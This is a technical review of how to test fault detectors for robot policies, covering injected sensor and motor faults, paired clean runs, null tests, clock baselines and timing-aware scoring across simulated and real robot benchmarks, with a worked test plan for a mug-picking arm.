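A fault's effect can depend greatly on the stage at which it begins, and a test with only one onset would miss this. In *Blackout vs. Freeze*, Suh, Han and colleagues (2026) blacked out or froze one of a simulated arm's two cameras, either at the start of a rollout or after the gripper had closed. When the wrist camera froze at the start, π0.5 succeeded in none of 150 rollouts. When it froze after the gripper had closed, π0.5 succeeded in 69 percent. For the camera that views the whole scene, the later freeze raised success only from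 3 to 7 percent.

Randomizing the fault's onset doesn't fully remove the advantage of knowing the time. Danesh and Fern compute AUROC within each run, comparing the scores after onset with those before it. A score that only counts steps is always higher after onset, so it would reach 1.0 wherever the fault began. Pooling the steps of all runs would lower this only to 0.83 if onsets were spread evenly over the rollout, because later steps are more likely to be faulty. Removing the advantage requires a comparison with runs that have no fault.

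### Editing a recording or injecting while the robot runs

A tester can add a fault to a finished recording or inject it while the policy controls the robot. Editing a recording is safe and takes little effort, and the tester can reuse one recording for many different faults, but the policy can't react to a fault added after the run.

Suppose the policy receives new readings at every step, moves the hand toward the mug at 1 cm per step, and stops it when the readings show that it has arrived. If the tester delays the readings in a recording by three steps, the recorded hand still stops at the mug. With the same delay in a live run, the policy stops the hand three steps late, so the hand travels another 3 cm and may knock the mug over.

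Mittag and colleagues create their five sensor and timing faults, including the delay, by editing recordings, so the delayed readings are paired with the actions of a policy that received them on time. Danesh and Fern corrupt the readings before the policy receives them, so its later actions reflect the fault.

A policy can also take time to react to a fault. Suh and colleagues found that with a frozen wrist camera, the arm's movement commands had almost exactly the same direction during the first 20 steps as in normal runs. Between steps 50 and 79, the directions were practically unrelated. An edited recording would lack this divergence, so the fault would look harder to detect for any monitor that reads the policy's actions.

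An edited recording can also make a fault too easy to detect. If a tester changes only the recorded finger width to imitate a stuck gripper, the images still show the fingers closing and the mug rising. A detector could detect this contradiction, which a real stuck motor would never produce. Mittag and colleagues therefore inject their motor and movement faults live. They log the policy's command separately from the action the simulator carried out, and PEDM receives only the command. If it received both, it could detect a stuck motor by comparing them.

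The log should also record what the fault changed in each run, because the same injected fault can have different effects from one run to the next. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) found this with AI agents that use software tools. In the mug task, for example, a motor that sticks after a firm grasp may change nothing that matters.

### Paired clean runs and the null test

A paired clean run has the same random seed as the faulty run, but no fault. The seed is the number that determines all random choices in a simulation, so a live faulty run and the clean run are identical until onset. The tester compares the faulty run's scores after onset with the clean run's scores from the same steps. A score that only counts steps is the same in both runs, so its AUROC is exactly 0.5.

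The null test uses only clean runs. The tester pretends that a fault began at some step, labels everything afterward as faulty, and computes AUROC. Since no fault occurred, a useful score should have an AUROC near 0.5. A much higher AUROC means the score rises during normal operation.

Mittag and colleagues show how large this effect can be. One of their detectors, Lyapunov divergence, measures how quickly the spacecraft's recent path separates from the most similar path in normal recordings. Its average AUROC over the nine faults was 0.901 when they compared steps after fault onset with steps before it. In the null test, it scored 0.812 without any fault. Its average fell to 0.539 against paired clean runs, barely better than guessing. PEDM fell much less, from 0.935 to 0.874.

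A tester who has only the null result can roughly correct a detector's score by subtracting the null result and adding 0.5. For Lyapunov divergence, this gives 0.901 − 0.812 + 0.5 = 0.589, close to the paired result. Comparing early steps with late ones can also make a detector look worse than it is, as it would for kernel density estimation. Its null result was only 0.376, which means its scores tended to be lower late in a normal run.

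Pairing cannot fully isolate a live fault because the two runs drift apart after onset. At step 80, for example, the clean arm may be holding the mug while the faulty one hovers over the table. The comparison then measures both the fault and its consequences. Kernel density estimation did best on the stuck engine, but Mittag and colleagues caution that it detects the resulting unusual flight, not the engine fault itself.

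A real robot has no seed that makes two runs identical, so repeated attempts often end differently even from the same starting scene. A tester can return the objects to the same positions and alternate clean and faulty runs, so that changing daylight or warming motors affect both groups alike. The tester then compares groups of runs instead of exact pairs.

The table summarizes the three designs.

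| | Danesh and Fern | Nasvytis and colleagues (correlated noise) | Mittag and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated tasks | Seven | Three, plus a signal that is only noise | One |
| Faults | Four in sensors, four in dynamics | Noise in the readings or in the robot's state becomes correlated | Nine |
| Onset | Random | Random | Step 166 of 500 |
| Injection | Live | Live | Five in recordings, four live |
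| Severity | Mild enough to avoid an early crash | Set by loss of reward | Scale from 0 to 1 |
| Normal data for AUROC | Steps before onset | Steps before onset | Same steps of a paired clean run |

A new test can combine the random onsets and live faults of the two older benchmarks with the paired clean runs of the newest.

### Whether injected faults resemble real ones

Testers inject the faults they think of and can easily program, which may not be the ones that occur in use. *DataTrace* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that find the causes of errors in data pipelines, compares injected faults with ten real incidents, and the two sets had no fault categories in common. The more capable models still did better on both, which suggests that injected faults can help compare systems even when they differ from real ones. But ten incidents are weak evidence, and the result may not hold for robots.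 An average detection rate over injected faults is even harder to apply to real use, because it depends on how many faults of each type the tester included.

A detector trained on faults may also learn traces of how the tester produced them. Vieira, Bauler and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a more realistic evaluation of machine learning models*, describe this problem in ball bearing diagnosis. When recordings of the same damaged bearing appear in both the training and the test data, a model can learn to recognize that bearing instead of the damage. In several earlier studies they review, accuracy fell from near 100 percent to between 40 and 60 percent when researchers separated the training and test data more strictly.

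Part of that drop could have come from training on fewer bearings. Vieira and colleagues therefore kept each trained model fixed and changed only the test data, and the model still did worse on bearings that were not in its training data. Models trained on artificial damage can also do much worse on damage that developed in use.

A robot simulator can leave artifacts in the test data. A dropped reading may be exactly zero, and a locked joint may be perfectly still, whereas a real locked joint trembles slightly. The injection software may delay every message by a few milliseconds. A detector trained only on successful rollouts can't learn these artifacts, but it may react to them because they are unusual.

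As a check, the tester can run the injection software at zero severity, where a detector should do no better than chance. If the detector was trained on faults, the tester should also hold back some fault types, or faults made in a different way, for the final test. A faulty run and its clean partner share a starting scene, so they should both go in the training data or both in the test data.

Real faults can supplement the injected ones. *RoboDx* (2026), a benchmark for the diagnosis and repair of robot software, includes 97 real bug fixes alongside its injected faults. *BT-Agent* (2026) bases some of its faults on failures that occurred in simulation. In several of these, the robot reports success without completing the action, so a monitor cannot rely on error messages.

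A tester can also create the same fault in simulation and on real hardware. *RflyMAD* (2023), a collection of drone recordings, does this by making a motor suddenly lose 15 percent of its thrust. The recordings come from pure simulation, simulation connected to real flight hardware, and real flights. The paper then uses transfer learning, which adapts a model from one kind of data to another, to test how well the simulated data can replace real data.

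A fault's effect in simulation may also not carry over to the real robot. With the scene camera black from the start, π0.5 succeeded in 29 percent of Suh and colleagues' simulated rollouts, but in nine of ten attempts on a real arm. The real task was different, so the gap doesn't come from the simulator alone, but it does show that a fault severity chosen in simulation needs to be checked on the robot.

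### A test plan for the mug-picking arm

This plan tests detectors in a simulation of the 12-second mug task. Every rollout continues to step 120 even if the robot succeeds earlier, so detectors cannot infer the outcome from its length. All rollouts, including those for calibration, have independent noise of 0.3 cm in the hand-position reading. This noise can later become correlated without becoming larger.

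The tester injects nine types of fault live, each at three severities.

| Fault | Mild | Medium | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise in the hand position grows | 0.6 cm | 1.2 cm | 2.4 cm |
| Noise becomes correlated but stays the same size | φ = 0.5 | φ = 0.8 | φ = 0.95 |
| Finger-width reading drops out | 10% of steps | 30% of steps | 60% of steps |
| All sensor data arrive late | 1 step | 3 steps | 8 steps |
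| Camera image freezes | For 8 steps | For 24 steps | Until the end |
| Gripper motor misses commands | 30% | 60% | 100% |
| Arm moves less far than commanded | 90% of the distance | 75% | 50% |
| The same loss of movement develops over 30 steps | 90% | 75% | 50% |
| Joint readings come from another good rollout | 1 joint | 2 joints | 3 joints |

When the finger-width reading drops out, the test repeats the last valid value instead of sending exact zeros, which would reveal the fault. The severities are starting points. In a pilot with ten runs per setting, the tester checks that mild faults leave most rollouts successful and that severe ones cause many failures, as far as the fault type allows. The tester makes any changes to the severities before running the first detector.

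The main test uses 60 new seeds, each with its own random fault onset. The onset falls in steps 11 to 39 for 20 seeds, while the hand approaches the mug, in steps 40 to 59 for another 20, during the grasp, and in steps 60 to 90 for the last 20, after the lift begins. Each seed keeps the same onset for every fault and severity, so one clean run can be paired with all 27 of that seed's faulty runs. The seed also has to fix the random noise the policy uses to generate its actions. Repeating a few clean runs with the same seeds shows whether they are identical.

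| Purpose | Runs |
|---|---|
| Pilot: 27 settings × 10 seeds | 270 |
| Successful rollouts to calibrate the thresholds | 199 |
| Faulty runs: 27 settings × 60 seeds | 1,620 |
| Paired clean runs, also used for the null test | 60 |
| Zero severity: nine fault types × 10 seeds | 90 |
| New tablecloth but no fault | 60 |
| Other clean runs, to measure false alarms | 200 |
| Total | 2,499 |

This comes to 8.3 hours of simulated robot time, plus any failed attempts while collecting the calibration rollouts. The tablecloth runs show whether a detector responds to harmless changes, but only if the policy still succeeds in them. For the null test, the tester labels each clean run as if a fault had begun at the onset time for its seed.

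Sixty runs per setting give a moderately precise estimate of the detection rate. If a detector catches the fault in 80 percent of them, the 95 percent confidence interval is about 68 to 88 percent. A single phase of the task has only 20 runs, which would widen the interval to 58 to 92 percent, enough to show only large differences.

A smaller test on the real arm can use three faults that software can imitate safely: a frozen image, a delay of three steps, and a gripper that stops responding to commands. With 20 runs of each fault and 20 clean runs, in random order, the arm moves for 16 minutes, not counting table resets. Someone should stand at the emergency stop throughout, because the detectors are still under test.

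## What injected-fault tests have found

No detector in the published tests catches every injected fault well. Each responds to one kind of evidence, such as jumpy readings or a movement that doesn't match the command, and some faults produce little of that evidence.

### Nine faults in a simulated spacecraft

Mittag and colleagues tested eight detectors on the nine faults in their LunarLander benchmark, with 20 faulty runs per fault. They trained the detectors on 30 normal runs and compared each faulty run with its paired clean run. PEDM, the ensemble of learned motion models, had the highest average AUROC (0.874). The window-features detector, which measures how unusual statistics such as slope and variance are over recent steps, averaged 0.839. Kernel density estimation averaged 0.730, ensemble disagreement 0.720, the autoencoder 0.705 and Mahalanobis distance 0.649. Lyapunov divergence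 (0.539) and CUSUM (0.495) did little or no better than guessing.

The table shows the best and the fastest detector for each fault. Delay is the average number of steps from onset to alarm, and a run without an alarm counts as 334 steps, the number remaining after onset.

| Fault | Best detector | AUROC | Delay | Fastest detector: delay (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | Window features | 0.999 | 0.1 | The same |
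| Dropout | Window features | 0.998 | 0.9 | The same |
| Broken correlation | Window features | 0.999 | 0.0 | The same |
| Regime switch | Density | 0.997 | 0.0 | Mahalanobis: 0.0 (0.981) |
| Sensor delay | PEDM | 0.697 | 322.8 | Window features: 72.6 (0.533) |
| Stuck actuator | Density | 0.919 | 45.3 | Mahalanobis: 32.1 (0.889) |
| Changed dynamics | PEDM | 0.927 | 297.3 | Window features: 26.9 (0.899) |
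| Action-conditioned dynamics | PEDM | 0.636 | 334.0 | CUSUM: 145.9 (0.470) |
| Gradual drift | PEDM | 0.869 | 326.1 | Window features: 81.3 (0.799) |

Noise and dropout make readings jump from one step to the next. The simulated craft moves smoothly and its sensors are exact, so even a few jumps in a window are easy to detect. Shuffled readings also jump, so the 0.999 result for that fault is weak evidence that window features can detect a broken correlation without such jumps.

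A density score can detect a regime switch because the switch moves all readings into a range where the normal runs have almost no examples. It can also detect the stuck engine, because the resulting flight is unusual. However, a threshold low enough to flag 95 percent of the faulty steps would also flag 51 percent of the clean ones.

PEDM takes each command into account, so it does best when the craft's response to its commands changes.

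### Why two faults stayed hard

A delayed reading is a real reading from a few steps earlier, so it looks normal by itself. Only its match with the current command can be wrong, and often the two still match. If readings arrive five steps late, PEDM predicts the next position from the position five steps ago and the current command, but the next position in the recording resulted from the command given five steps ago. When the craft was firing the same engine then as now, the prediction is correct and PEDM detects no fault.

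In the action-conditioned fault, the craft moves abnormally only when the policy fires the main engine, but Mittag and colleagues label every step after onset as faulty. Suppose the policy fires that engine on a share f of the steps. An ideal detector might score all of these steps above every clean one, yet be unable to tell the remaining steps from clean ones. Its AUROC would be

f + (1 − f)/2

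With f = 0.27, this is 0.64, about what PEDM achieved, so the low figure may come partly from the labels. It could also mean that PEDM misses the fault even when the engine fires. Scoring only the steps where it fires would show whether that is the case.

Severity matters as well as the type of fault. For changed dynamics, the researchers tested PEDM at five levels.

| Increase in every movement | AUROC | Clean steps flagged if 95% of faulty steps are |
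|---|---|---|
| 15% | 0.608 | 70% |
| 30% | 0.714 | 56% |
| 60% | 0.826 | 40% |
| 90% | 0.882 | 29% |
| 120% | 0.927 | 17% |

The last row matches PEDM's result for this fault in the main comparison, so the craft in that comparison apparently moved more than twice as far as it should have at every step. A worn motor that causes a 15 percent error would be much harder to detect.

### A good ranking but a late alarm

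PEDM ranked faulty steps above clean ones better than any other detector, but it was also the slowest to raise an alarm, taking 272 of the 334 available steps on average. It raised no alarm in any run with the action-conditioned fault. Its alarms came late or not at all because Mittag and colleagues set its threshold at the highest score in normal data held out from training.

For example, suppose 99 of 100 normal steps score 1, and the one step when the craft's legs touch the ground scores 20. A fault then raises every score to 3. The faulty steps outscore 99 percent of the normal ones, so AUROC is 0.99, but none of them reaches the threshold of 20.

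Most of the other detectors used a high percentile of the normal scores instead, which allows some false alarms and makes their short delays hard to interpret. On the sensor delay fault, window features raised an alarm after 73 steps on average, but their AUROC of 0.533 was close to guessing, so many of those alarms would probably have come without the fault. The result for changed dynamics is more convincing, because window features ranked the steps almost as well as PEDM and raised the alarm 270 steps sooner. A fair comparison of speed would still require the same false-alarm limit for both detectors.

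The problem also occurs with another threshold rule. Nasvytis and colleagues tested PEDM with a cumulative-sum rule and a target false-alarm rate of 1 percent. On Reacher, a simulated arm that moves its tip to a given point, PEDM had an AUROC of 0.95 to 0.99 on four severe faults. But its average detection time for three of them was 192 to 201 steps, in rollouts of about 200 steps.

### Where the researchers' expectations failed

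Mittag and colleagues correctly expected density to do well when readings shift and PEDM to do well when movements change. They also expected ensemble disagreement to respond to changed movements, but it was not the best detector for any fault. Window features did better than expected, catching noise and dropout as well as changes in timing.

CUSUM most clearly fell short of expectations. It should suit a fault that grows slowly, but PEDM, window features and other methods outranked it on average, and it did not lead on gradual drift. One likely reason is that normal flight also contains long deviations. Suppose a normal descent keeps the score one standard deviation above its overall average for 50 steps. With a slack of 0.5, CUSUM's running total rises to 25 and takes another 50 steps at the average score to return to zero. During that time, a clean run can have as high a total as a faulty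 one. CUSUM also helps little when a fault barely changes the score it adds up.

CUSUM can still be useful as an alarm rule applied to a stronger detector's scores, which is how the two older benchmarks use it. A good score already removes much of the normal variation.

### Which older results hold up

In a benchmark published in 2021, Danesh and Fern trained four kinds of model to predict the next sensor readings from earlier ones, using 10,000 normal rollouts for each of seven simulated tasks. They then tested the models on 1,000 rollouts with each fault. Averaged over the models, AUROC ranged across tasks from 0.92 to 0.96 for sensor faults, but only from 0.77 to 0.83 for changed dynamics such as altered gravity.

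A sensor fault changes the predicted reading directly, while altered gravity changes each movement only slightly. Their models also didn't receive the policy's actions, so they couldn't check whether a movement matched its command. PEDM can make this check. Nasvytis and colleagues note that in its original tests, PEDM beat the best of these older models on almost all tasks with changed dynamics.

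In the 2026 results, sensor faults were again easier to detect than dynamics faults, except for sensor delay, which the 2021 benchmark did not include. Delay was harder to detect than most changes in dynamics. A better rule is that a sensor fault is easy to detect if it makes the readings themselves look unusual.

The 2021 alarm times are less convincing. Average delays were only about 5 to 7.5 steps, but false alarms occurred on 9 to 18 percent of normal steps. In the pole-balancing task, the false-alarm rate was 18 percent and sensor faults took 6.5 steps to detect. A program that raised alarms at random on 18 percent of steps would take 5.6 steps on average. The comparison is rough because real false alarms tend to come in runs, but a short delay means little when false alarms are that frequent. Danesh and Fern themselves call for false-alarm rates orders of magnitude lower.

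In tests with injected faults, predicting 10 or 20 steps ahead detected slow sensor drift much better than predicting one step ahead. If a reading drifts by 0.01 cm per step, a one-step prediction is off by 0.01 cm, while a 20-step prediction is off by 0.2 cm. But the monitor has to wait 20 steps to check the longer prediction. Predicting further ahead also made detection worse when a sensor suddenly shut down.

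Nasvytis and colleagues (2024) found that PEDM failed to detect correlated noise in most of their simulated control tasks, as it had in the pure-noise signal described earlier. DEXTER had the highest AUROC in 17 of 18 tests with correlated noise in the sensor readings, and in 11 of 12 with the noise in the robot's state. In the pole-balancing task with noisy readings, DEXTER detected the change after 13 to 23 steps, while PEDM took 79 to 199. The LunarLander benchmark has no fault of this kind, so it doesn't test this finding, but it shows again that a detector needs a window of readings to catch some faults.

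The 2024 study also compared minor and severe versions of ten more ordinary faults. DEXTER had the higher AUROC on nine of the ten minor faults, and PEDM on nine of the ten severe ones. PEDM's weakness on minor faults fits its result of 0.608 at the lowest severity in 2026. Unexpectedly, DEXTER's AUROC was lower for the severe version of nine of the ten faults. The researchers attribute this to DEXTER's need for a longer stretch of data, which accounts for slow alarms but doesn't fully explain why larger faults would be harder to distinguish from normal operation.

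Neither of the older benchmarks uses paired clean runs, so their rankings are more trustworthy than their exact figures.

### How far the lander results reach

The 2026 benchmark has paired clean runs, but it covers only one policy in one simple simulator and has no camera images. The uncertainty-score tests described earlier did include a frozen wrist camera, a fault that was hard to detect.

There were also only 20 runs per fault. In the null test on clean runs, the 95 percent confidence intervals for AUROC were 0.09 to 0.23 wide, so a lead as small as density's 0.03 over Mahalanobis distance on the stuck engine could easily be due to chance.

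Exact simulated readings make some faults easier to find than they would be on a real robot. In *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?* (2026), joint data from a simulated arm revealed some failures, but the signals were so small that noise in a real arm's joint sensors would hide them. The paper therefore treats its scores as optimistic upper bounds.

### Faults in real aircraft

*Automatic Real-time Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Aerial Vehicles* (Keipour, Mousaei and Scherer, 2019) tested a consistency-based fault detector on 22 flights of a real drone with a two-meter wingspan. A modified autopilot cut the engine or froze control surfaces mid-flight, and a safety pilot could take over at any time. During each flight, the detector learns a simple linear relation between a command and its measured effect, such as commanded and actual roll. It raises an alarm when the prediction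 error is large compared with earlier errors. The detector caught 88 percent of the faults, and 88 percent of its alarms were correct.

Average detection times were 0.21 seconds for the rudder, 0.36 for the elevator, 2.28 for the engine and 3.31 for the ailerons, which control roll. The way each part failed probably explains much of the differences. The rudder stuck to one side, which turns the aircraft at once. The ailerons stuck in their neutral position, which has no visible effect until the autopilot tries to roll the aircraft. After an engine failure, the aircraft loses speed only gradually.

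Keipour and colleagues warn that the method may miss gradual faults. The detector keeps updating its model in flight, so it can learn a slowly changing response as normal. PEDM avoids this weakness because its model stays fixed after training.

These flights became part of ALFA, which *UAV-SEAD* (2026) describes as the most commonly used collection of drone anomalies. The collection is small for measuring detection rates by fault type. *TGTV* (2026), which introduces a newer detector, uses 36 faulty flights from it, with 23 engine, eight aileron, four rudder and two elevator labels. The detection rate for two elevator faults can only be 0, 50 or 100 percent.

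Faults in flight can be caused physically as well as through software. In *Rotor-Failure-Aware Quadrotors Flight in Unknown Environments* (2025), researchers also hit a hovering drone's propellers with a wooden stick and made it fly without one of them. Their detector triggered a change in the flight controller, and the drone kept following a figure-eight path after losing the propeller.

### Faults in real robot arms

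*FactoryNet* (Petersen, Jawahar and colleagues, 2026) analyzed recordings of a real six-joint arm that moves cans. The test data contain 755 runs that each have one of 12 faults, and 419 normal runs. A small neural network learned from 948 other normal runs to predict each motor's torque, or turning force, from the commanded motion. The network's average error over a run was the anomaly score. The table compares this score's AUROC on seven of the faults with that of the best earlier detector, which estimates the density of all 130 recorded signals over time.

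| Fault | Torque prediction | Density of all signals over time |
|---|---|---|
| Motor current wrongly timed | 0.992 | 0.998 |
| Extra weight on the arm | 0.958 | 0.941 |
| Unstable platform | 0.928 | 0.961 |
| Extra friction in a joint | 0.800 | 0.966 |
| Wrong can weight | 0.762 | 0.851 |
| Arm drops the can | 0.718 | 0.962 |
| Arm hits a cable | 0.676 | 0.847 |

Torque prediction works best when a fault changes the load for the whole run. A dropped can or a brushed cable affects only part of the run, and the network processes each moment separately, so it can't detect an unusual sequence. This agrees with the simulated tests in which window-based detectors caught faults that PEDM missed.

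The choice of signal mattered even more. With the same commands as input, the network had an average AUROC of 0.948 when it predicted readings from torque sensors in the joints, 0.828 for motor torque, and only 0.613 for joint positions and speeds. An industrial arm's controller corrects the arm's movement, so if someone bolts a weight to the arm, the motors push harder and the arm follows nearly the same path. The fault appears in the torque but hardly at all in the position. A PEDM-style monitor that predicts only positions could work well on the lander and poorly on such an arm.

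The AUROC of 0.948 is slightly higher than the earlier detector's 0.936, but it is the best of several signal combinations tried on the same test data, so it may overstate the detector's performance. Adding signals did not necessarily help, since AUROC fell to 0.762 when the network used all 124 other signals to predict motor torque. These arms also ran fixed programs, and a learned policy's movements would vary more even without a fault.

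Petersen and colleagues also injected faults into two arms of their own, for example by putting towels under the base or a cardboard box in the arm's path. In these tests, they trained classifiers on labeled faults. On one arm, a UR3, AUROC was 0.85 to 0.90 for fault types that were in the training data and recorded in the same session. For new fault types from another session, it was 0.41 to 0.53, no better than guessing. On the other arm, AUROC reached 0.90, but the arm had run more slowly during the faulty runs, and speed alone gave an AUROC of 0.73 to 0.78. For the two fault types largely free of this slowdown, AUROC was 0.83 and 0.82.

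Training on simulated faults did not solve the shortage of real ones. Classifiers trained in an ordinary simulation did no better than chance on either real arm. The researchers then adjusted the simulator to match one real fault, a box that weighed 1.2 kg instead of 0.6 kg. A classifier trained on these simulations detected the heavy box from the real arm's motor current with an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98, compared with 0.61 before the adjustment. But the adjustment used recordings of that fault on the real arm, so the method does not help with faults that nobody has recorded.

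## Scoring detectors for timing, false alarms and added information

Tests with injected faults mostly compare single steps from before and after the fault. But a robot operator needs to know, over a whole task, whether an alarm is likely to be genuine and whether it comes early enough to help.

### Rare failures

Suppose a robot attempts a task 1,000 times and fails 50 times. A detector that catches 90 percent of the failures and raises false alarms in 10 percent of the successes has a balanced accuracy of 0.90. It raises 45 correct alarms, but also 95 false ones in the 950 successes, so its precision, the share of alarms that are correct, is only 45/140, or 32 percent.

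In a test with 500 failures and 500 successes, the same detector would raise 450 correct alarms and 50 false ones, a precision of 90 percent. Researchers often change the scene to cause more failures, so the precision they measure can be far higher than it would be on a robot that usually succeeds. The area under the precision-recall curve, which Seligmann and colleagues use, has the same problem. Random guessing scores about 0.5 when half of the rollouts fail and about 0.05 when 5 percent do. AUROC and balanced accuracy don't depend on how common failures are, so they don't show what share of alarms will be false.

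For 90 percent of its alarms to be correct at a 5 percent failure rate, this detector could raise only five false alarms in 950 successful rollouts, a rate of about 0.5 percent. Even if it raised no false alarms during testing, a tester would need about 570 successful rollouts to be 95 percent confident that its false alarm rate is within this limit.

### Detectors that only wait

Many simulators end a rollout as soon as the robot succeeds but let a failing robot continue to the time limit. Suppose every success ends by step 30 and every failure runs to step 60. A clock baseline, which reads no sensors and always raises its alarm at step 31, would catch every failure with no false alarms, giving it a balanced accuracy of 1.0.

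The lengths of real successes and failures usually overlap. Li and colleagues derive the highest balanced accuracy that any clock can reach in that case. A clock that waits until step τ has passed raises an alarm in exactly those rollouts that last longer than τ. If S(τ) is the share of successes that have ended by step τ, and F(τ) is the same share for failures, the true-positive rate is 1 − F(τ) and the true-negative rate is S(τ). Their average is

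balanced accuracy = ½(1 + S(τ) − F(τ))

The best clock uses the step with the largest gap, D, between S and F. The ceiling is then ½(1 + D).

For example, suppose 80 percent of successes end at step 30 and the rest at step 50. An operator stops 10 percent of failures at step 25 and another 30 percent at step 45, and the rest run to step 60.

| Clock waits until after step | Successes already over | Failures already over | Balanced accuracy |
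|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0% | 10% | 0.45 |
| 30 | 80% | 10% | 0.85 |
| 45 | 80% | 40% | 0.70 |
| 50 | 100% | 40% | 0.80 |

The largest gap is 0.7, so the ceiling is 0.85. A tester can compute the ceiling from the rollout lengths before running any detector. Li and colleagues examined 25 sets of published rollouts, and the ceiling was at least 0.76 in 21 of them. Because the ceiling uses the test results to pick the best step, which a real clock can't do, they also recommend giving a clock the same calibration rollouts and alarm rule as the detector under test.

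Differences in length can also help a detector that does read sensors, because every extra step is another chance to raise an alarm. Suppose a detector's score is pure noise and has a 2.3 percent chance of crossing the threshold at each step. It would raise an alarm in about half of the 30-step successes and three-quarters of the 60-step failures, which gives a balanced accuracy of about 0.62.

On LIBERO, failed rollouts are so much longer than successful ones that step count alone predicts failure perfectly. For the LIBERO-Spatial tasks, *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026) reports a median of 28 replanning steps in failed rollouts and 13 in successful ones.

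To isolate the effect of the stopping rule, Li and colleagues recorded 816 new simulated rollouts with GR00T N1.7, a VLA from NVIDIA, without further training. The policy succeeded in 316 of them. The clock's threshold was the 95th percentile of the lengths of successful rollouts. When every rollout continued to the time limit, the clock had a balanced accuracy of 0.500, since it can't distinguish rollouts of equal length. When the researchers ended the same rollouts at the moment of success, its balanced accuracy rose to 0.965. The clock caught every failure and raised false alarms in 7 percent of successes.

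Li and colleagues acknowledge that this result was "nearly fixed by construction". Every failure ran to the limit, so the clock was bound to do well as long as most successes ended sooner. The experiment still shows how large the effect can be when neither the policy nor its behavior changes.

Elapsed time is legitimate evidence, since a robot that has taken twice as long as usual is probably in trouble. But a detector with cameras and neural networks should do better than a simple timer.

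### Comparing rollouts of equal length

The most direct remedy is to let every rollout continue to the time limit, as in the test plan for the mug-picking arm. This isn't always practical, because a robot that has finished its task may have no demonstrations to guide what it does next. It could knock the mug over or produce high scores unrelated to the task.

A tester can instead cut all rollouts of a task to the length of the shortest one, as *SAFE* does. This can change a detector's score a lot. In *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026), one monitor that tracks how long the robot's hand has stayed nearly still had an AUROC of 0.979 on full rollouts but 0.637 when scored on just an early part of each task. Some of the difference may be real detection ability that the shorter test can't measure, because a robot often stalls late in a task. For example, if the quickest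 success takes 20 of 60 steps, cutting every rollout at step 20 removes all evidence of a mistake at step 40.

Rollout length can also predict failure if the tester cuts rollouts to a different length for each task and then pools the tasks. Suppose one task has rollouts cut to 20 steps and a 10 percent failure rate, while a harder one has rollouts cut to 60 steps and an 80 percent failure rate. With 100 rollouts of each, a score equal to the number of steps has a pooled AUROC of 0.85, because the longer rollouts come from the task with more failures. Within each task, all rollouts have the same length, so the AUROC is 0.5. The tester should therefore compute AUROC for each task before averaging.

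A tester can also choose a step and compare only the rollouts still running at that step, using their scores up to then. These rollouts have all lasted equally long, so a detector that only tracks elapsed time scores 0.5. The method comes from medical statistics, where researchers compare only the patients still under observation at a given time. Unlike cutting every rollout to the length of the shortest, this method lets the tester examine later parts of the task.

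When the GR00T rollouts stopped at success, a score for how unfamiliar the camera image looked had an AUROC of 0.905, compared with 1.000 for the clock. In the fixed-step comparison, the image score had the higher AUROC.

| Share of the time limit | Successes still running | Failures still running | AUROC, image score | AUROC, clock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 226 | 500 | 0.731 | 0.5 |
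| One half | 81 | 500 | 0.759 | 0.5 |
| Three quarters | 42 | 500 | 0.682 | 0.5 |

The image score therefore contains information beyond elapsed time. However, the rows cover different groups of rollouts. The successes left at three-quarters of the limit are the slow ones, which may include awkward grasps and second attempts, so they are harder to tell from failures. One of the four tasks had only one success left by the halfway point. Li and colleagues require at least five successes and five failures to report a result for a task.

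A policy that seldom fails leaves too few failures for scoring a detector. In *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency*, only 14 of 500 rollouts failed, and every confidence interval for AUROC included 0.5. The paper rightly interprets this as a lack of data rather than evidence that its detectors don't work.

### Giving credit for early alarms

A tester can also keep the full rollouts and give less credit for late alarms, as in the tests of ReAP. Römer, Kobras and colleagues define time-weighted accuracy as

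½(average of (1 − t/T) over failures + share of successes without an alarm)

where t is the step of the first alarm and T is the maximum length. A missed failure earns zero. A detector that never raises an alarm scores 0.5, and one that always does so at the start scores about the same.

In the first clock example, an alarm at step 31 of 60 scores 0.48 for each failure, so the clock's score falls from 1.0 to 0.74, which is still well above 0.5. The size of this drop depends on how soon successes end relative to the time limit. If successes took as long as 55 steps, the clock would score only 0.53. If they ended by step 30 but the tester raised the time limit to 120, it would score 0.87. A tester who uses time-weighted accuracy should therefore still report the clock's score.

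Seligmann and colleagues combine timing with precision. At each threshold, they compute the precision and the average detection time as a fraction of the rollout. A missed failure gets a detection time of 1, because it becomes evident anyway when the rollout reaches its time limit. They summarize the best combinations of the two as the area under a curve, so the result doesn't depend on one threshold.

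Both measures count time from the start of the rollout, so a false alarm before the fault can score better than a prompt, correct alarm. If the gripper motor in the mug task sticks at step 40 of 120, an alarm at step 41 scores 0.66 in time-weighted accuracy, while a false alarm at step 5 scores 0.96.

To avoid this, someone has to mark when each failure began. For *SAFE*, people marked the step where they thought the failure happened or the robot needed help. Seligmann and colleagues consider such labels arbitrary when a robot can retry, because a missed grasp becomes a failure only if later attempts also miss.

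Marking when each failure begins can change how a detector's results look. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) compares two monitors on simulated tasks. One raised alarms sooner on two sets of tasks, but 29 to 38 percent of its alarms came before the failure began, compared with 7 to 21 percent for the other. Some of these early alarms may have been real warnings, while others may have been false alarms in rollouts that happened to fail. A tester can estimate how many were false by checking how often the monitor raises alarms by the same step in successful rollouts.

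The same paper shows how much a long recording after the failure can raise a detector's score. In simulation, 64 to 66 percent of the images from failed rollouts came after the failure began. On a real robot, where an operator stopped failing attempts early, the share was only 9 to 14 percent, or about two seconds. Trained on equally few rollouts, the monitor had a median AUROC of 0.86 to 1.00 in simulation but only 0.60 and 0.70 on two real tasks. The paper attributes the gap to the shorter recordings. If so, many simulated results partly measure how well a detector recognizes a robot that failed some time ago.

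### What a detector adds to time and robot state

A detector can outperform a baseline that uses only elapsed time and still add little to the information from simpler sensors. If a mug slips out of the robot's hand, the camera image becomes unusual, but the fingers also close further than they should, so finger width may be enough to reveal the failure. To measure what the camera adds, a tester can train one model on time and robot state, train another on the same inputs plus the image score, and compare them on new rollouts.

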